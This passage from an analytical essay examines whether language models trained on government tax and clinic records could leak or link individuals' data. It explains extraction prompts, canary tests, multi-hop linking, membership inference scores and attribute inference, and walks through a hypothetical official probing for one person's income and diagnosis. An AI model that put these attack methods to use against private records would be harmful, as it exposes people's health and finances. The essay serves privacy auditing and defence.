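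In the first test, the model was given up to 400 tokens of a patient's timeline and predicted the next 100. Its predictions improved with more context, both for patients in its training data and for patients who weren't. The gap between the two groups was at most 0.7 percentage points, so nearly all of its success came from general patterns of illness and treatment.

Stibbe and colleagues next tested something closer to what someone might want to know about Ana. They chose 300 training patients and 300 unseen ones, all with a diagnosis of depression. They gave the model just enough of each patient's history to distinguish it from every history in the training data, leaving out the depression, and had the model continue it 20 times. At its best point in training, the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for unseen ones. It also produced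 one in 11.0% of continuations for training patients who had no such diagnosis. Because the rate was no higher for training patients with depression than for unseen ones, the 16.4% is not evidence that the model had memorized their diagnoses. The prompts were short, though, and in some records the diagnosis may have come too late for the model to reach it.

In their last test, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model after adding a random letter, A or B, to the end of each patient's timeline. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed this way of testing for memorisation, using rare or unique sequences, in *The Secret Sharer*. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) points out that random additions make a good control because nobody can infer them from the rest of the data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect recovery, the model scored 0.549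 for training patients and 0.500 for unseen ones. A model that Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000.

The letters came to 228,508 bits in all, which would fill only about 0.2% of the model's capacity at 2 bits per weight. The model also had many chances to learn them, since the reported settings imply roughly 500 passes through the data. A likely explanation is that each letter was one token at the end of a timeline that averaged 1,269 tokens, so learning it reduced the training penalty very little compared with learning general medicine.

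This is reassuring about models like Foresight, but less so about the ministry's. Stibbe's model had about 217 weights per patient for long, detailed histories. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned models with over a billion weights on a dataset containing 800 planted items, and the models reproduced many of them. A ministry that fine-tunes a large model on the short files of a small region would be closer to the second case. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) adds that the amount of memorisation doesn't always match the risk to patients, and proposes testing for individuals as well as the whole group. An average of 0.549 could hide a few patients whose records the model recalls well, although Stibbe and colleagues found few cases in which it was confident.

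### Is the data in the model?

Some people think it is a mistake to talk about a model giving records back. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, argues in *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026) that a model's weights encode probabilities across language and contain no retrievable entries. It describes memorisation as rare, mostly confined to repeated or highly predictable text, and dependent on contrived prompts. It concludes that the law should look at what models disclose, not at what is inside them. Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, takes a similar view in *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*. He notes that training software cuts a name such as "Edward" into "ed" and "ward", pieces that also serve in "edit" and "forward". In his view, the model keeps the pieces and the general patterns but not the associations that make them information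 about a person.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) take the opposite view in *The Files are in the Computer*. Writing about copyright, they argue that all large generative models memorise some of their training data and that the memorised part is in the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise treats extraction as the visible result of an imprint that training has already left on the weights.

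On the technical question, Cooper and Grimmelmann have the better argument. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people had random birthdays, so a model that gives thousands of them correctly without any outside files must have the information in its weights. Yeong says that ChatGPT can give the address of Singapore's first prime minister without searching the web. This requires some lasting association between a name and an address, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about associations. He is right that such reproduction is often partial or wrong, and that nobody designed the model for looking people up. ICLE is also right that the weights contain no rows, but that doesn't show that a record is absent. It is mainly a reason to doubt that anyone can correct or delete a record in a model.

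Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 outputs, ranked them by various signs of copying and checked 1,800 promising ones. They found memorised text in 604 of those, or 33.5%, and the best combination of methods reached 67%. ICLE cites the study as evidence that memorisation is rare, but its rate of about 0.1% comes from comparing the 604 cases with all of the more than 600,000 outputs, most of which the researchers never checked.

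Neither percentage is the true rate for GPT-2. The 33.5% is too high because the researchers deliberately picked suspicious outputs. The 0.1% is a minimum, though ICLE presents it as an estimate. The researchers wrote "at least 604 (or 0.1%)" in their paper and called the figure an "extremely loose lower bound".

The share of all outputs that contain copied text is useful for judging how often ordinary users will come across it by accident. Even if that rate is correct, it doesn't measure the risk to Ana, because an official who is curious about her will ask about her specifically. Her risk depends on the chance that the model answers correctly.

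ICLE also cites rates of about 1–4% in recent company evaluations, in which a model has to continue a passage word for word. Results for short government records will probably differ, partly because the model has fewer tokens to get right. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 96.4%, it will complete a 50-token passage only 16% of the time, but a three-token income 90% of the time. A model can therefore fail a 50-token test and still easily reveal Ana's income. A short answer is also easier to guess by luck, so a test for one needs a control.

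ICLE itself gives the other reasons, saying that repeated and templated text is the most likely to come out, and that private people are fairly safe because their details rarely appear many times on the web. In a tax file, almost everyone is a private person, every record follows a template, and fine-tuning may go through the whole file many times. Only the words around a phone number are predictable, although ICLE describes the numbers themselves as predictable text. A model can produce the right digits only from memory or by luck. GPT-2 had also memorised random strings, including one of 87 characters that occurred 10 times in a single document. The 604 confirmed cases included contact details for 16 private individuals.

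*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that some open models memorised certain copyrighted books so thoroughly that almost the whole text can be reconstructed. But popular books probably appear many times on the web, in whole and in quotation, so the finding doesn't show that a model would retain as much about each of several million taxpayers. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, once a dataset without duplicates became large enough for the model, the model completed training texts hardly more often than unseen ones. It can still be possible to tell that a text was in the training data even when none of it can be extracted.

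### Ana's income

Ana's tax record gives her income as 28,400. If that figure occurs once in the files of a whole country and the ministry trains the model on them in a single pass, the model will probably not retain it. The model is more likely to retain the figure if it recurs in monthly reports, amended returns and copies sent to other offices, if the ministry makes dozens of passes, or if the file covers few people and the model is large. Someone who knows Ana's taxpayer number and roughly how the records are worded is more likely to extract the figure than someone who has only her name.

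Suppose a clinic official gives the model Ana's taxpayer number, 40718, says she works at Norte Bakery, and asks what she earns. The model answers 28,400. The official can't look this up in the tax file, and the figure might be a guess based on what bakers usually earn. He can ask the question 100 times with Ana's number, then 100 times with invented numbers, keeping the bakery in the description. If 28,400 comes up in 30 of the answers for Ana's number and in only one or two for the invented ones, the model is very likely reproducing her record. If it comes up equally often for both, her number isn't affecting the answer.

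For a cleaner test, the ministry could add invented taxpayers with random incomes to the training data and keep a second list of invented taxpayers out of it. Nobody could predict those incomes from a job or an address. If the model gave the right figures far more often for the first list than for the second, the ministry would know that the model was recalling individual tax records, and roughly how often. The ministry would have to add each invented taxpayer as many times as a real one appears, because a single copy would make the model look safer than it is.

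The official's test can also mislead him in the other direction. If Norte Bakery pays all its bakers 28,400, the model may have learned the figure from the records of Ana's colleagues. It would then give the same answer for her number and for an invented one, and he would conclude that it was guessing, even though the answer was her income.

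## Does training link two systems' facts about one person?

A model that has memorised both Ana's employer and her diagnosis may still be unable to connect them. Whether it can connect them depends partly on how the tax office and the clinic identify her. They might use the same number, use different numbers that a third table matches, or share only a name and a few details. An official might also search in the opposite direction, from an illness to the people who have it.

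The timing of the link also matters. Training might let the model go straight from a fact in one system to a fact in the other. Or the model might hold the facts separately and combine them when someone asks, by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

Ordinary databases usually keep the tax table and the clinic table apart and join them only when somebody runs a query that needs both. A model that joins facts only when it is asked a question can therefore still do what a linked database does.

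### A shared number

If both offices had filed Ana under one citizen number, 5517, the training text would include "Citizen 5517 works at Norte Bakery" in one place and "Citizen 5517 has epilepsy" in another. An official could ask the model where citizen 5517 works, then ask what illness she has, and write down the two answers together. The model would only have to look up each fact, because the official would link them.

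Models can do such lookups very well under good conditions. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each worded five ways. After practising on questions about some of these people, a model correctly answered 97% of simple questions about others, such as when a person was born. Real files may not repeat each fact in several wordings, and the chance of recall varies for the reasons given in the previous section.

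A name can link two records just as a number can. Ana's two records both call her Ana Ruiz, so if nobody else has that name, she is in much the same position as citizen 5517. But if one Ana Ruiz is a baker and another has epilepsy, the model learns both facts after the same two words, and an official who asks about Ana Ruiz may get an answer that combines the first woman's job with the second woman's illness. Matching software would normally compare their dates of birth before joining the records, but training has no such step.

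The ministry could avoid this by removing the names and leaving each system with its own numbers. The model would then need some other way to link Ana's tax record to her clinic record.

### Different numbers and a table that connects them

Another office may keep a table with the line "Taxpayer 40718 is patient C-226". If the ministry trains the model on that table too, an official can ask what illness taxpayer 40718 has. This is a two-hop question because the model must link 40718 to C-226 and then C-226 to epilepsy.

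The table already links the systems, so anyone who has it and both sets of records can join them without a model. But the trained model might make the join available to people who have none of these files.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested something very similar with fictional people. They invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to combine these two facts. The training data gave them in separate documents, in 30 wordings each.

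For 450 of the triplets, the training data also contained the two-hop question with its answer, both with and without the intermediate step. This gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, and Balesni and colleagues tested the models on two-hop questions about these. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

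All four models recalled the single facts, and they answered the two-hop questions with high accuracy when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right city about the same probability as an answer picked at random from the test.

Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to help the models. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it may identify Hay too late to look up where she was born. The researchers trained Llama 3 to store the marriages in lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, but its immediate answers remained close to chance. They also trained one of its layers to represent Hay when the question mentioned Russ's spouse. The model learned to do this for the training examples but not for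 new people.

Llama 3 did better than chance when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, or when the researchers supplied both in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suggest that in a shared document the model can learn to link "Russ" directly to "Showing". If they are right, joining Ana's records into one document before training would give the model a direct link that it doesn't get from separate documents. The developers of life2vec and Foresight joined records from their registers in much the same way.

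Llama 3 also had some success when it already knew one of the two facts. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked about the creator of her favourite language. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts without writing out the steps.

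### One new fact and one old one

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, has since made this kind of combination much more reliable. In a typical test, researchers train a model on the fact that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then ask it who her country's head of state is. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answers "Japan" when asked about her citizenship, but it often gets the head of state wrong. It may name her old country's head of state or just answer "Japan" again.

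Shi argues that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" in its last layers. But to get from Japan to its head of state, the model needs to represent Japan in its middle layers, as it does when it reads the country's name. Shi has good evidence for this. When Shi inserted the original model's internal state from reading "Japan" at the right place in a fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model answered far more of the questions correctly.

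Shi's training method adds a penalty that pushes the model towards that state:

$$\frac{\lVert h(\text{her country of citizenship}) - e(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}{\lVert e(\text{Japan}) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the fine-tuned model's internal state at a chosen layer at the end of the phrase, and $e$ is the original model's state at the same layer when it processes "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A second penalty keeps the model from also changing the countries it associates with other people.

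Shi tested the method on 213 questions with three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. All three scored 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.62 and 0.71 with the new method. With the original facts, which they had learned in earlier training, they scored only 0.51 to 0.54. Shi also used a test by Balesni and colleagues that combines an invented fact with a known one. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.49. The ceiling was 0.67, its accuracy when the question named the middle term.

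This doesn't settle what would happen with Ana's records, because all 213 questions combined a new fact with an old one. The model had been trained on many texts about Japan before Shi taught it the new facts, so it already had a useful internal state for Japan. A model that was never trained on the clinic's files has no such state for C-226, so its internal state when it processes that number can't contain anything about epilepsy.

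The ministry might get around this by training on the clinic's records first and then using Shi's method to teach the model the connecting table, though Shi did not test that. The ministry would also have to specify in training which patient number the model should aim for when it reads about each taxpayer. Its training code would then contain an explicit matching step, which an auditor could find.

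Shi reports accuracies of 0.85 to 0.89 for questions in which both facts were new. But in those questions the answer was something the model had just learned to say, and ordinary fine-tuning scores 0.81 to 0.89 on questions with such answers. Shi also trained a separate set of added weights for each case, so the model had few new answers to choose from, whereas a model trained on a whole clinic's diagnoses would have to pick out Ana's.

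### Why joining two new facts is harder

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on made-up symbols. They trained it on every fact separately and on some examples that joined two facts. The model learned to answer a new two-hop question only if the second fact had already served as the second step in one of the joined examples. Longer training did not remove this limit.

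The lower layers found the middle term in both situations, but the problem was in the upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. The upper layers therefore aren't trained to start from a middle term and look up a fact about it. For Ana, the second fact is that patient C-226 has epilepsy. If no training example combines this fact with another, the model will probably be unable to use it as a second step without writing out the first.

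This limit may depend on the model's design. Zhang and colleagues also tested a design that passes information through the same layers twice, so that the layers that look up facts run again once the middle term is available. It did substantially better on the questions that the ordinary design had failed.

Joined examples about some people, such as volunteers who let a ministry link their files, may not teach a model to join everyone else's records. Karmim and colleagues gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, then asked models questions such as when someone's friend was born. They tried nine ways of adding joined examples about part of the population. When the models answered without writing out steps, accuracy reached 76% for people in that part but stayed at 1–2% for everyone else in all nine conditions. The models seem to have learned particular connections instead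 of a general method.

Karmim and colleagues used models with at most 774 million weights, and the results for larger models are mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models on real-world facts that the models had learned in their original training. They left out questions whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, since a model could answer those from direct association. On the remaining questions, they counted how often a model that knew both single facts could combine them without writing out the steps.

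The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the middle term was a country, but only about 5–6% when it was a year. The figure for countries is less certain because it rests on only 166 of the 7,232 questions. Success rates for a patient number seem more likely to resemble those for a year than those for a country, because France appears in many contexts in training data, while C-226 might appear in a handful of sentences with the same layout.

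A later part of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* shows that models can struggle to connect facts even when the prompt supplies them. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were born in the same years as these, and asked when one of the others was born. No model with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably beat the one-in-three odds of guessing correctly. Some reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

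None of these two-hop experiments included the strongest models of 2026. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at combining facts without writing out the steps, but that may no longer hold. A ministry would be unwise to rely on this weakness in a model it has not tested.

### Joining at question time

Even if the model can't immediately say what illness Ana has, it has joined her records if it can write "Taxpayer 40718 is patient C-226. Patient C-226 has epilepsy." The extra step hardly matters to someone who wants to know about her. If the ministry stops the model from writing such steps, the official can ask for her patient number and then ask what illness patient C-226 has.

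Either the official must know which steps to take or the model must infer them. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small models on short fragments of longer chains and asked them to produce whole chains. Without examples, the models usually failed because they couldn't infer the order of the steps, though they could fill in the right values once they had it. A single worked example in the prompt sharply improved their results. An official who knows that a connecting table exists could easily write such an example.

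Balesni and colleagues may have succeeded with written steps partly because their training data spelled out the steps for 450 triplets. A ministry's training data might include no such examples for its own numbers. But a chain with only one middle term is simple, and the model doesn't need to plan it if the question is split in two.

Joining in writing can leave evidence, which is one advantage for Ana. If the operator logs the written steps, an auditor may see that the model went from a tax number to a patient number. But the log may not be complete because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, written steps don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. And if an official asks the two questions a week apart, each log entry will look like an ordinary lookup.

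### No common key

When records have no shared number, usable name or connecting table, someone has to match them by their other details, which language models have made much easier. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) describes a method that matches records using small open models and needs no examples of correct matches. For each record, it first collects candidates from the other file that are similar in meaning or share sequences of letters. A second model then processes the record together with each candidate and scores the pair, and the software picks the candidate with the highest score.

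In one test, the method matched about 200 political candidates in California to voter records, linking "Tony Daysog" to "Anthony Honda Daysog", for example. It was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.5% for fuzzylink, which uses a language model to label training examples, and 23.0% for fastLink, an established statistical method that also needs no examples.

Matching unrelated files has become easier since 1973, when its difficulty made a master file seem remote to the HEW committee. Dasanaike's method runs on an ordinary computer and finishes typical jobs in minutes. But in the test, the software had to choose a match for every candidate, so the results don't show how well it detects that a person has no match. Many of a clinic's patients are children or others who pay no tax, and software that always chose a match would give each of them a stranger's tax record.

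Dasanaike's method also compares records it is given. To use it on the ministry's model, someone would first have to get the model to write out the records. If the model reproduced each of Ana's two records correctly half the time, independently of the other, it would get both right only a quarter of the time.

It's harder to say whether training could match the records by itself. The best evidence that something similar can happen is in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about code-named cities, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement revealed that City 50337 was Paris. The researchers gave only distances to cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't identify a city from a close neighbour, and they added some random error to the distances.

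To identify City 50337, the model had to combine evidence from many separate training documents. It named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out its reasoning. It could also use what it had learned. When given a choice between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

This looks a lot like identifying the person behind a pseudonym. Patient C-226's age, district and clinic visits might be scattered over many documents, none of which identifies her, but together they might fit only Ana. The city test was much easier, though. The model was trained on 5,045 statements about each hidden city, whereas Foresight's patients averaged about 175 events each. There were only five hidden cities, all famous, and the model had already learned a great deal about them, so it was connecting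 new information to old, as in Shi's experiments.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models. So a model can sometimes infer from its training an identity that no document states, but there is no good evidence that it can do this for one ordinary person among millions.

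### Searching by attribute

An official might start with Norte Bakery rather than Ana and ask which of its employees have epilepsy. With a linked database, he could get the list in one query. A language model has more trouble, because it mainly learns to recall facts in the order the training text gives them.

If the clinic's records say "Ana Ruiz, patient C-226, has epilepsy", training teaches the model to produce "epilepsy" after her name but gives it no practice at producing her name after "epilepsy". Researchers call the resulting failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes it as a model training on a fact $A\,R\,B$, where $R$ relates $A$ to $B$, and then failing to get from $B$ back to $A$ through the inverse relation $R^{-1}$.

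Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with four sets of invented facts. One fact was that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey through Time*. The training data gave many of the facts in both directions, so that models could learn that facts can be reversed, but gave the test facts in only one. Models with standard training scored close to 0% when asked for the other direction.

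Two kinds of training that hide words and make the model restore them did much better, scoring from 17% to 100% on the three sets for which Coda-Forno and colleagues give exact figures. But when the researchers never hid the word that the reverse question asked for, the score fell to 0%. In the models' internal states, the two directions of a fact looked like separate entries, so even the successful models had apparently not learned a general way to reverse facts.

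life2vec learned partly by restoring hidden tokens, which might seem to make it better suited to this kind of search. But its task was to restore life events from other life events, not to name the person they belonged to.

A ministry's files may already contain facts in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that when training includes both orders, models answer almost equally well in either direction. A worker's tax return might give her name and then her employer, while the employer's payroll report gives the name of the business and then its staff. A model trained on both might be able to say who works at Norte Bakery. If the clinic also keeps a register of patients arranged by illness, the model might be able to name some of those with epilepsy too.

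The reversal problem is also much less severe for well-known facts in large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as recalled only if a model could answer questions about it in both directions. By that standard, the strongest models, including GPT-5, failed on only 25–33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list of answers. Reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and helped especially with reverse questions. The web probably states many of these facts in several ways and in both directions, so models may do considerably worse on private records.

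An official can also avoid reverse questions by using only ordinary lookups. If he has a list of Norte Bakery's staff, he can ask the model about each person's health. If he has no list but knows that taxpayer numbers have five digits, he can write a program that goes through all 100,000. For each number, it asks the model for the employer, the matching patient number and that patient's diagnosis. This is much slower than a database query, and a limit on the number of questions could stop it.

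The resulting list could contain many mistakes. Suppose 700 of 100,000 people have epilepsy, and the model correctly identifies 80% of them (560 people) but wrongly attributes epilepsy to 1% of the other 99,300 (993 people). Only 36% of the 1,553 people on the list would have epilepsy. A public health department would find such a list nearly useless for most purposes, but the list would still expose 560 patients and put 993 other people under suspicion of an illness they don't have.

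The following table compares the four situations on the assumption that the model has memorised the individual facts.

| How the official reaches Ana's records | Does training alone link the facts? | Does reasoning at question time link them? | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems use the same number, or a name that nobody else has | It attaches both facts to the same key, which is enough for two lookups | Yes: the official or the model puts the two answers together | Strong for invented facts in several wordings; less certain for real files |
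| The systems use different numbers, and the model has also learned a connecting table | Apparently not, unless the training text also joins that person's facts | Yes: the model writes down the middle number, or the official asks two questions | Strong for the models tested, but these don't include the strongest models of 2026 |
| The systems share only similar details | Perhaps occasionally; nobody has shown it for ordinary people | Yes, if someone can first get the model to write out both records | Strong for matching visible records; weak for matching facts held in weights |
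| The official starts from an attribute, such as an illness | Mostly not, unless the files give the facts in both directions | Partly, and asking about each person in turn avoids the problem | Strong that standard training causes the difficulty; weaker on its size for private records in large models |

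## What can a model infer about someone it has not memorised?

Even if the ministry's model never produces Ana's diagnosis when an official asks for it, he may still be able to find out whether her clinic record was in the training data. That would tell him little if the record came from a general clinic, which treats many people. But if the ministry also trained the model on a register of people in treatment for addiction, her presence in that register would itself be sensitive.

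### Was her record in the training data?

Training makes the words of a record more probable, and membership inference is a search for that change. The official writes out the record he suspects exists, as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. He then compares the ministry's model with a reference model that never saw the record:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{ministry}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

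He needs the reference because some records are easy for any model to predict. If the score is above a threshold, he concludes that the record was in the training data.

Researchers judge such a test by its true positive rate, the share of training records it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of other records it wrongly flags. They also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

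A test can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, 500 of a region's 100,000 adults are in the addiction register. A test with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly flags 995 people, so even if it identifies all 500 members, two thirds of those it flags are not in the register. This is why researchers measure how many true positives a test finds at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

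Many published tests for whether a text was in a model's training data looked better than they were, because researchers had compared old Wikipedia articles, which were in the training data, with new ones, which were not. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that identified 94.7% of the old articles at a false positive rate of 5% by counting words, without using the model. For a fairer comparison, they took a model partway through training on randomly ordered data and sampled texts it had already processed and texts it had not yet reached. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published tests did significantly better than chance.

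Those six tests used no reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, each on a random half of a dataset, to compare models that had and hadn't seen each text. With ordinary single-pass training, the AUC stayed below 0.7. When they trained one model for ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

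They also found that a model can reveal that a text was in its training data even when it is very unlikely to reproduce the text. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But it would have taken about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated one stage in the official training of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion weights, but replaced about 0.2% of the data with documents of their own. They had arranged these documents in similar pairs and used a coin flip to choose which one of each pair to include. The officially released model was an unusually good reference because it was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

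After one exposure, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the test detected only 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. For research papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were easier to detect. With a threshold set specifically for such posts, the test detected 52% after one exposure. Government records are also short and formulaic, so the 3.8% figure may understate the ministry's risk.

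Fine-tuned models are much more exposed to membership inference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test for whether a text was in the fine-tuning data, which compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. The test uses only the places in the text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, because both models usually do well elsewhere. It measures how fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token at each of those places, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases.

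When all 7 billion weights of a model were fine-tuned on news articles, this test caught 99.0% of training texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 98.1% at 0.1%. When fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, the figures were 17.6% and 4.3%. The ministry could therefore reduce this risk considerably by training only added weights. In another experiment, the false positives were mostly short texts, averaging 94 tokens compared with 363 for all unseen texts, so an official should be wary of a positive result for a one-line record.

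If the test flags 98.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, it would flag about 490 of the 500 people in the invented addiction register and 100 people outside it, so about 83% of those flagged would be members. At rates of 3.8% and 1%, it would flag 19 members and 995 non-members, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be members. In either case, the official must be able to write out something close to the actual record.

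It is much easier to test whether a model was trained on a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs of records would give an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A clinic that suspected the ministry of unannounced training could run the test with 13 records it had handed over and 13 similar ones it had kept. But the clinic would also need an almost identical model trained without its records. If it had only an earlier published version of the model, it would need 87 pairs.

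It would also have to choose the comparison records carefully. In the OLMo experiment, training on many research papers led the model to assign higher probability even to papers it had never seen. That increase was nearly twice the further increase from training on a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on a clinic's patient records may become better at predicting the records of patients it has never seen.

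### Filling in a missing fact

An official who can test a whole record can also test several versions of it. He writes one version in which Ana has epilepsy, one in which she has diabetes and one in which she has asthma, then keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. This is a form of attribute inference, the use of a model to work out an unknown fact about a person from known ones.

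The main objection is that the model may have learned nothing from Ana's records. Statisticians routinely fill gaps in data using patterns among other people, which they call imputation. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of guessing a construction worker's sex. If 98% of construction workers are men, someone with no record of the worker can guess "male" and nearly always be right.

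They also re-examine a 2014 study that concluded that a model for setting doses of the drug warfarin exposed the patients in its training data. The attack did 22% better than guessing from how common each answer was, but only 3% better than the same attack on patients who were not in the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans tested the objection on Texas hospital records in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022). They trained a small neural network on 50,000 patients to predict which surgical procedure each had undergone. Simulated attackers then each picked, from 10,000 candidates, the 100 patients they were most confident were Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. Each attacker also had some records of other patients to learn general patterns from. The table gives the share of picks that were correct.

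| Attacker's access to the network | 5,000 other records | 500 other records | 50 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imputation only) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Can query it | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Can inspect its internal workings | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with only 50 other records learned a lot from inspecting the network, mainly about the population, while one with plenty of records gained almost nothing from it. Jayaraman and Evans trained the network again without the Hispanic patients whom it had exposed and imputation had missed, about 39 in each run. The new network still exposed about 23 of them.

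The network was small and was not trained to reproduce records, so a language model fine-tuned on sentences about named people might behave differently. Imputation can also be harder in practice than in an experiment, because outside data may not match the training population. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) reports that attacks using the model do better than imputation on highly vulnerable groups when the patterns within groups differ.

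An average can also hide a few people about whom an attacker is nearly always right. Francis and Wagner recount a dispute over the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau said in 2019 that someone could correctly reconstruct 46% of the population's records from its published tables. Critics then showed that random assignment based on national statistics did about as well. In 2023 the Bureau excluded everyone in the largest racial or ethnic group on their block and still found more than 900,000 people, 0.3% of the population, whose race or ethnicity an attacker could predict with 95% precision.

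### With and without Ana

To check whether the model is inferring a fact about Ana from other people's records or has memorised it from hers, the ministry can train a second model in the same way on everybody's records except hers. Suppose 0.7% of the population has epilepsy. An official tells both models Ana's age, her trade and that she earned almost nothing in March, then asks how likely she is to have epilepsy.

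If the model trained without her records gives 15% and the model trained with them gives 16%, nearly all of the increase over 0.7% comes from other people's data. If the second model gives 80% instead, the extra 65 percentage points come from her own records. With only the ministry's model, the official can't tell whether 80% comes from her records or is a good guess based on other people's data.

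In practice, comparing one pair of models isn't enough. Hayes and colleagues found that their verdict on the same text could change when they changed the random order of training. If five models trained without Ana's records gave answers between 11% and 19%, an answer of 16% from a model trained with them wouldn't show that her records had made a difference. The ministry would have to train several models with her records and several without, which is expensive. Alternatively, it could leave out a few hundred randomly chosen people at a time and compare the average answers about people inside and outside the training data.

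*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) uses a less compute-intensive method, comparing a model's guesses with those of an otherwise identical model trained on an entirely separate dataset. But if the two datasets cover different sorts of people, this could explain some of the difference between the models' guesses.

The ministry would also have to remove information about Ana from other people's records, such as her employer's payroll return or a sister's clinic note about epilepsy in the family. Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a mathematical guarantee, but it also requires deciding which data count as Ana's.

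### What two systems reveal together

The 15% in that example depends on a pattern that neither agency could have found alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 700 of 100,000 workers have epilepsy and that 2,000 workers had one month with almost no pay. A seizure can put someone in hospital or cost them their driving licence, so 300 of the 2,000 have epilepsy:

$$P(\text{epilepsy}) = \frac{700}{100{,}000} = 0.7\% \qquad P(\text{epilepsy} \mid \text{gap in pay}) = \frac{300}{2{,}000} = 15\%$$

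The tax office can count the 2,000 and the clinic can count the 700, but neither can count the 300, because that requires knowing which patients had a gap in their pay. Once someone has counted them, the tax office can apply the 15% to anybody with such a gap, including people who have never been to the clinic. If it assumed that everyone with a gap was among the 15%, it would be wrong about 85% of them.

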